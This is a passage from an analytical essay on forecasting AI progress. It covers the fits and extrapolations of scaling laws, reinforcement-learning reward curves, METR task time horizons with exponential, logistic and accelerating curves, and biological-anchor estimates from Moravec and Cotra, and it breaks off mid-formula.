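Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a similar conflict among their own laws. Their recommended amount of data grew so slowly that their law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and wrote that the laws must break down at or before that point, which they thought was many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations.

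The formula also treats all tokens as equally useful. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found in small experiments that better datasets contributed more to efficiency between 2019 and 2025 than better model designs did. So the data may improve while *D* stays the same, and a forecaster who projects only the token count will miss the gain.

The newest figures from the large laboratories have this ambiguity. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the stage in which models learn to predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Raschka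 (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as evidence against the view that pretraining had plateaued.

They are good evidence for that, and they count against forecasts that extended the 2022–2025 trend by date. They do not show whether the exponents of the scaling law have held, because the horizontal axis is the release date. The same acceleration could come from faster growth in compute, better data or better training methods.

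Outsiders also can't safely assume that compute explains most of it. Kaplan, the 2020 paper's first author and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own pretraining losses. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, his colleague Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. McCandlish said people tended to overestimate the figure.

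### Beyond the fitted range

Scaling laws have been used to extrapolate successfully. Marin, an open research project, trained a set of models called Delphi and registered a forecast before its largest run, which took 10^23 operations. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss, Marin reports on the page for one of the models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*.

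However, an accurate forecast required more than the right data and a standard formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. The project's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average. A plain fit of Hoffmann's formula to the smaller runs missed by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much. That error is larger than the whole improvement from 100-fold growth in the table above.

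In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined how much forecasts can differ even when everyone uses Hoffmann's formula. They took four sets of training runs, including the Delphi runs and Besiroglu's reconstruction of Hoffmann's data, and fitted the formula's five constants by the usual method. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of compute in each set. The compute needed to reach the same target loss differed between the highest and lowest curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

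Some of that spread arises because the usual method doesn't find the best fit. Its errors were between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best still disagreed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this a Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Marin's forecast was accurate, and the team deserves credit for registering it in advance, but a different team could have fitted the small runs equally well and been badly wrong.

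Much of the disagreement concerns *E*, the loss that no amount of training removes. Small models are far above this floor, so it is hard to estimate from their losses. Hoffmann's constants put it at 1.69 and Besiroglu's at 1.82. Suppose a forecaster expects some new ability to appear at a loss of 1.75. A developer would reach that loss with about 4 × 10^27 operations on Hoffmann's constants, but could never reach it on Besiroglu's because it is below the floor.

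The choice of formula can also change the estimated floor. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to the same 117 training runs. Hoffmann's has an average error of 1.03% and implies a floor of about 0.2. A more complicated formula has an average error of 0.82% and implies no floor above zero. This improvement in fit is too small to support a claim about unlimited progress.

Kaplan and colleagues left *E* out of their formulas, though they knew the trends had to level off eventually. With their exponent of 0.05 for loss against compute, 100 times more compute would lower a loss of 1.974 to 1.57, well below either estimate of the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that omitting *E* gives much poorer fits and exponents that are far too low. In this case, past results do help to choose between the alternatives.

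A constant exponent is itself an assumption. Hoffmann and colleagues saw their curve bend slightly, and straight lines through the first, middle and last thirds of the data led to different predictions. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that lets the exponent change. With one break, it is

*y* = *a* + *b* × *x*^(−*c*₀) × (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*)

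where *x* is a resource such as compute and *y* is a measure of performance such as loss. Well below *x* = *d* the exponent is *c*₀, and well above it the exponent is *c*₀ + *c*₁. The constant *f* sets how gradual the change is. Further breaks add further factors of the same kind. Caballero and colleagues report considerably more accurate extrapolations than with other formulas on a large collection of tasks. Their formula can also describe performance that gets worse before it improves, which a simple power law cannot.

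A fitted scaling curve cannot reveal a sharp break before the data come close to it. Suppose the scaling exponent starts at *c*₀ = 0.3 and changes by *c*₁ = −0.2 around *d*, so that progress slows there, and *f* = 0.1, which makes the break sharp. At a tenth of *d*, the removable part of the loss (everything above *a*) differs from an unbroken power law by about two parts in a trillion. At 100 times *d*, it is 2.5 times as large as it would be under the unbroken law. Careful measurements might detect a more gradual break earlier, since with *f* = 1 the gap at a tenth of *d* is already about 2%.

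A reviewer could put such a break anywhere beyond the data, so each one needs a reason, as the hiring stop in the workshop did. A shortage of fresh text is one reason, because it would make the loss level off even if Hoffmann's constants stayed the same.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train models further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of answer that earn high scores more likely. Loss is no longer the natural measure here, so researchers plot the reward, for instance the share of problems solved. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

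*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the reward at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the reward rises. *A* and *B* are unrelated to the constants in Hoffmann's formula. Khatri's team spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) on experiments with different training methods. A run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the best combination closely followed the curve they had predicted from the early part of the run.

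Other researchers use a straight line, which has no ceiling, against the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits both forms to the same training runs, and each has an average R² above 0.99. The forecasts are reliable up to about twice the fitted compute for mathematics and the average score, but less reliable for coding and planning.

This agreement settles little, as an example shows. Suppose the reward starts at 0 with a ceiling of 0.6 and *B* = 1, and a straight line is tangent to the S-curve at its midpoint.

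| Compute, as a multiple of *C*_mid | S-shaped curve | Logarithmic line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.404 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.645 |
| 100 | 0.594 | 0.991 |

Between half and twice the midpoint compute, training noise would hide the difference between the two forecasts. At 100 times the midpoint, a model would solve about 59% of the problems under the forecast with a 60% ceiling, and nearly all of them under the straight line. The line must fail soon after that, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, but this doesn't show that the 60% ceiling is correct.

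Khatri's long run is evidence that a curve with a ceiling can forecast well, but the ceiling is specific to a particular model and method. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, a larger model in the same study overtook a smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling, though they slowed progress at first. If a training run is levelling off at 61%, a forecaster can reasonably predict how that run will end, but predicting the end of progress from reinforcement learning would require assuming that developers will change neither the model nor the method.

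### From loss to abilities

Few people outside AI laboratories care about loss for its own sake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do, and they left open whether lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks.

The way people score a task can affect how sudden a model's progress looks. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. A forecaster who scores only whole problems would see a sudden leap and miss the steady progress on each step. The choice of scoring explains some apparent leaps, but others remain whichever measure researchers try.

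In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often performance follows loss in a regular way, using 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested language models in 2024. They counted a task as predictable if performance was roughly linear in a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) were predictable. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear line or had no trend.

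The text used to measure loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, both collections of web text. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they measured loss on computer code, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

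They then looked at ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found that three behaved differently in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, performance followed a clean trend in one study but changed direction in the other, which offered a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in one study, but only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was clearer in the other study, which covered a wider range. So the 39% describes particular experiments, and some irregular tasks might look regular with more data.

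There is also good evidence that models with lower loss are more capable. Lourie and colleagues cite several studies in which models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss. Chinchilla, which had a lower loss than Gopher, scored higher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU and lower on only four. Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks, because some of the irregularities cancel out. A forecast that the next model will be better at most things is therefore more reliable than a forecast that it will be able to do one particular thing.

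Marin forecast individual test scores for Delphi in two steps. The first uses compute to predict how well a model will predict the text of correct answers, and the second converts that into a test score. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) checks the procedure on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by hiding the results of the larger models. The second step, an S-shaped curve, fits well, but when enough of the large models are hidden, the first step becomes inaccurate and the forecasts are poor. The errors in that test came from the scaling law for compute, rather than from the relation between prediction and ability, on which Lourie's criticism concentrates.

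Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability, since it changes what a model can do after that loss is measured. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and a forecaster who looked only at pretraining loss would have expected no improvement.

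OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models as part of a proposal that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, who wants laboratories to agree on shared measures, accepts that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. A limit on loss would also give laboratories a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Any limit based only on pretraining loss that GPT-4o met would also have allowed the step from GPT-4o to o3.

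## Task time horizons and the choice of curve

Pretraining loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this more directly by giving models tasks that people have also been timed on. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* has compared METR's chart of time horizons to Moore's law. Like the usual plot of Moore's law, the chart has calendar time on its horizontal axis, so anyone who extends it assumes that money, chips and research effort will keep growing roughly as they have.

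### From human times to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers estimated.

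Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, the team fitted a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1, a model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

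The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had one of about 110 minutes. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than the horizon of any single model, because easy tasks in the suite would raise every model's horizon together without changing the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports them. In this re-analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope would also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals,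 since those tasks would then look shorter than they are, but this possible bias remains untested.

### Doubling times by window and suite

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones as models improved. Its revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is another update, with still longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

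| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 12-fold |
| Original suite, models from 2024 | 143 days | 34-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | About 70 days | About 1,400-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, whole record | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 100-fold |

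Starting from a model that can do a 40-hour week of work, the last three rates imply that models two years later could do about three months, one year and two years of work, respectively. All three forecasts are exponential and based on METR's measurements, so a forecaster who writes only that "the trend is exponential" could mean any of them.

The similar doubling times for the whole record, 207 and 196 days, are weaker evidence for the trend than they look. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that the two suites share 155 tasks, so the second suite did not test the trend independently.

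Much of the variation comes from the choice of window. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. A forecaster might read this as a steady acceleration, a single change of pace or a temporary burst. *METR time horizons now 10x year* takes the last view and predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A company can increase a small item in its budget much faster than its whole budget, but only for a while. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate as in the November update, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

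SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, has by far the shortest doubling time. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is partly due to its time estimates, which are for someone who already knows the code and may understate how long an outside contractor would need for the easier problems. That would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard problems and make progress look faster. So the choice of whose time to measure can change the slope of the trend as well as its level.

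### The exponential and the S-curve

METR defends the exponential in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also calls a logistic curve a poor fit, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit about as well. METR's better argument is that small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none.

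Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, did fit one. The three researchers, at the University of Pennsylvania, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted the curve

*h* = *γ* / (1 + *e*^(−(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂)))

where *d* is the release date and *γ* is the ceiling. The inflection point, after which the horizon gains less each month, fell on 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau was about as well supported as continued exponential growth.

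A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so we can estimate the ceiling by doubling the time horizons of models released around then. METR's first estimates were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If the inflection point lies between them, the ceiling is between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes. The later estimate for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes, also gives a ceiling of 3 hours 40 minutes.

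When Ge and colleagues dated their paper, 9 February 2026, METR's website already listed a longer horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, added on 19 December. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. It first measured that model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its curve fitting and lowered the figure to about 12. The confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), but even its lower end is well above the ceiling.

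The fit failed partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimized squared errors in the horizons, while METR minimizes squared errors in the logarithms of the horizons. A 10% error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, or 144 when squared. Estimating GPT-2's two-second horizon at 20 seconds is a tenfold error, but the difference is only 0.3 minutes, or 0.09 when squared. The S-curve's shape therefore depended on a handful of recent models, whose horizons had risen in nearly a straight line, and most of the six-year record had almost no influence on it.

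Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because METR had not tried to minimize that error. The fitting method can greatly affect the result. Another exponential in their table, which they fitted differently, had an error of 2,875, much further from METR's 340 than the S-curve's 27 is.

Scott Alexander's complaint about solar forecasts in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also applies to the simple S-curve, because anyone who expects growth to level off needs a reason for the date they predict. Ge and colleagues offer a reason in a second model, which multiplies two S-curves. One represents the basic ability of language models, and the other represents reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly in 2024. As one technology matures another takes off, and the product of the two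 curves can look exponential for years. On this view, extending METR's line assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving on schedule.

In this model, the inflection point for basic ability was in November 2024 and the one for reasoning was in June 2026. Its forecasts were close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. With basic ability nearly at its ceiling and reasoning halfway there, the horizon could at most roughly double after that. Extending METR's original trend from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 gives about seven hours in July 2026, so the model implies a ceiling of about 14 hours. Faisal writes that by November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

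Ge and colleagues allowed for new breakthroughs but gave no test for what counts as one, so a defender of their model could account for any record by saying that a breakthrough had occurred. They were more careful about their conclusion than many people who predict plateaus, since they also considered continued exponential growth plausible, but the ceilings in both of their fits were too low.

### AI 2027 and the accelerating curve

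Alexander is not a neutral judge of these curves, since he helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. One of the forecasting models behind it gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, all the later ones together add up to a finite total:

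*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*T*

With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The steps shrink in the way Ord requires for a singularity. Unlike an infinite speed, an infinite horizon is physically possible, because it would only mean that the model succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. The *AI 2027* team argued that going from a one-month project to a two-month project may take fewer new skills than going from one day to two. They added that an AI as good as people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

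In a long critique published in June 2025, the blogger titotal objected that the starting point hardly matters on a curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and the goal is a month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours. A model with a 15-minute horizon gets there in about 25 months, and one with a 15-second horizon, 60 times shorter, needs only seven months more. On an ordinary exponential, the same gap adds about two years. The forecast therefore depends very little on current ability and almost entirely on the assumed 10%.

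titotal also argued that the curve did not match the earlier record and that a widely shared graph showed a different curve from the one in the model. A section of the critique, headed "six stories that fit the data", set out several accounts of AI progress whose curves all agree with METR's points and then diverge. Each curve therefore has a reason behind it, unlike the polynomial in the chair example.

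Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, replied that several of the criticisms were correct and made changes, but still thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible. In December 2025 the group released a new model. It relates the time horizon to effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so a shortage of chips would delay progress even if the relation held. The new model put the full automation of coding later than the April model did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have since moved their forecasts earlier in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

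One version of the accelerating curve was wrong within months. A commenter in tdo's thread read a graph of it as predicting a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes at that success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at 50% success, and the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons suggests at most about 75 minutes at 80%. On that estimate, the graph was too high by a factor of three or more. This counts against that curve, but not against one that accelerates later or more gently.

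### What later measurements leave open

Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of about five hours, also provides a rough test of the exponential forecasts. Over the next year, that horizon would grow to 18 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 34 hours with one of 131 days, and 50 hours with one of 3.6 months. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a working week, or about 40 hours, which falls between the last two forecasts. It comes from a changed set of tasks, and Opus 4.5's horizon was itself uncertain, but the 196-day doubling time for the whole record now looks too slow for 2026.

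The same thing had happened to a forecast by Cotra, who works at METR. In January 2026 she calculated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours. About seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, she called the forecast much too conservative.

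These results do not show whether the trend is exponential, logistic with a higher ceiling, or accelerating. The next table starts all three curves from a 40-hour horizon. The exponential doubles every 3.6 months. The logistic curve starts at the same rate but has a ceiling of 400 hours. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

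| Months from now | Logistic curve | Exponential | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 6 | 115 hours | 127 hours | 133 hours |
| 12 | 237 hours | 403 hours | 576 hours |
| 24 | 380 hours | 4,060 hours | 55,000 hours |

These projections are equivalent for someone who asks whether models will manage a 100-hour task within six months. METR could not tell them apart at that point either, since the upper end of its interval for Opus 4.6 was twelve times the lower end. In two years, the curves predict that models will manage tasks that take about two months, two years and 27 years of work. In a February 2026 re-analysis, Jonas Moss similarly argued that METR's existing data cannot be used to distinguish between trajectories.

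The logistic curve's ceiling of 400 hours is arbitrary. Slower growth in chip spending could cause a ceiling, and so could a shortage of the long, computer-checkable tasks that reinforcement learning needs, but neither would produce a ceiling of exactly 400 hours.

### What a tenfold longer task means

On METR's chart, the distance from three minutes to 30 is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether these are also equal increases in difficulty for an AI. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate each task's difficulty for the systems, then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces. METR's method instead assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time.

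The spline rises almost in a straight line for most task lengths, but it is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI systems than shorter ones, so extending a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The spline models also predicted success better on groups of tasks held back from the fitting. Most of this improvement was in predictions for systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the new and old curves nearly coincide.

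The re-analysis therefore leaves the overall exponential in place, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute it. When they plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled plot matched METR's chart almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's numbers may measure general ability at these tasks better than they measure the length of task a system can do.

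The distinction matters more for forecasts than for past data, because nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond the longest tasks. Suppose that AI ability improves by one unit every four months and that each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty. The horizon then grows 64-fold in two years. At the same rate of improvement, it grows about 4,100-fold if doublings beyond 30 hours add only half a unit each, and eightfold if they add two units each.

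*AI 2027*'s main argument here is that a two-month project takes few skills beyond those for a one-month project, which is a claim about the curve between one and two months. The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes shows that longer tasks are sometimes not much harder, but it gives no reason to expect another flat stretch at two months.

### The success rate

Forecasters also choose how often a model must succeed. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50% but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. If the ratio is five, requiring 80% success instead of 50% at the same horizon makes the forecast date 2.3 doublings later, which is about 16 months at the original rate and eight months at the November 2026 rate.

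Many jobs require much more than 80%. We can rearrange the logistic formula to give the horizon at any success rate *q*:

*h_q* = *h* × ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^(1/*β*)

A fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies a *β* of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have an 80% horizon of eight hours and a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take more than two years to reach 40 hours. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend but cannot yet measure them, because that would require many more short tasks, and faulty tasks would strongly affect the results. Moss thinks even the 80% figures are wrong by an order of magnitude.

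Readers can also easily mistake the 50% figure, which is an average across tasks, for the chance of success on each one. For tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. For a user who could recognize a correct answer, three attempts with GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the mixed third, would raise the chance of success from 50% to only about 63%, compared with 88% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance.

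### Benchmark tasks and real work

Unlike most professional work, METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR's first paper included a small test of how much this difference matters. On problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A forecaster predicting when AI will replace the maintainers therefore has to use a shorter horizon than the one on the chart.

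Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as being novel or taking place in a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on them as on the less messy ones. This is evidence that the trend applies more widely, but every task in the comparison still had an automatic score. For the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

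*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a larger gap. Naam compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had published about how well their models do the companies' own work. He converted scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into estimated horizons on METR's scale. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier in September 2026, he estimated a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

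Part of that gap may come from the conversion, because METR did not measure these horizons itself. Naam also considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for any model. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the *β* of 0.86 used above, this makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, while the 50% horizon shrinks by only about a third. Combined with METR's gap between contractors and maintainers, which was also at least fivefold, this would produce a gap of 25-fold or more even if METR's trend were correct. Finding out whether these are the actual causes would require the companies' task records.

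A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by five doublings, or about a year and a half at the latest rate. Naam makes the stronger claim that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and no fixed delay will correct the forecast. But four months is a short record, and a company may change which tasks it gives its models in that time.

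## Biological anchors and the date of human-level AI

Another way to date human-level AI starts from the human brain instead of from what machines can already do. The forecaster estimates how much computation the brain performs, then extends the trend in computing power to find the year in which machines would match it. The trend has a long record, but the forecaster still has to decide how expensive the machine may be, and whether to count the brain's computation over a second, a lifetime or its whole evolutionary history.

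### Moravec's brain-sized computer

Hans Moravec made the best-known early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He began with the retina, whose workings scientists understood better than those of the rest of the brain. As Moravec later explained in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the retina processes about ten images a second, each of about a million points, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. The number of instructions per second needed to match the retina is therefore

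10 × 10^6 × 100 = 10^9

In 1988 Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations a second for the whole brain. In the 1990s he scaled up the same estimate by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

*Mind Children* projected that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The personal computer costs a ten-thousandth as much and arrives 20 years later, which implies that the price of computing halves about every 18 months. On the same trend, a $10,000 computer would reach that speed in about 2025. Using 10^14 instead of 10^13 would add five years to any of these dates.

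People disagree about which date Moravec forecast for AI. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". Some readers objected that 2010 was only his date for the supercomputer. They pointed out that in his book Moravec predicts "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028, and expects machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years.

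Moravec's own recollections support the readers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he wrote that the book predicted a $10,000 computer would perform 10^13 operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. He also didn't expect hardware alone to be enough. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995), he allowed about fifty years for robots to overtake people, through four generations of about a decade each.

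However, Moravec had earlier given the kind of date that Yudkowsky attributes to him. In 1974, when he put the brain at 10^12 operations a second, he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million Intel chips within ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer in about 20 years, if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on theirs. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely to him, so he waited for cheap machines. The main change was in how much he expected anyone to spend.

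Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10^13 operations a second. Human-level AI did not follow, which counts against dating it to the first large enough supercomputer, but Moravec had a reason to prefer the later date, since roboticists could not get time on such machines.

### Cotra's six anchors

Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain-like program, but developers of modern AI also have to train their systems, which takes far more computation. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, when human-level AI would arrive. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. Transformative AI means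 AI that changes the world economy, for instance by raising annual growth from about 3% to about 30%.

Cotra did not choose a single biological quantity. She used six, called anchors, and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | Quantity taken from biology | Median training compute, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Size of the brain, with feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
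| Genome | Information in the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Size of the brain, with feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Size of the brain, with feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | | More than any anchor | 10% |

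For the neural network anchors, Cotra used the formula

training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

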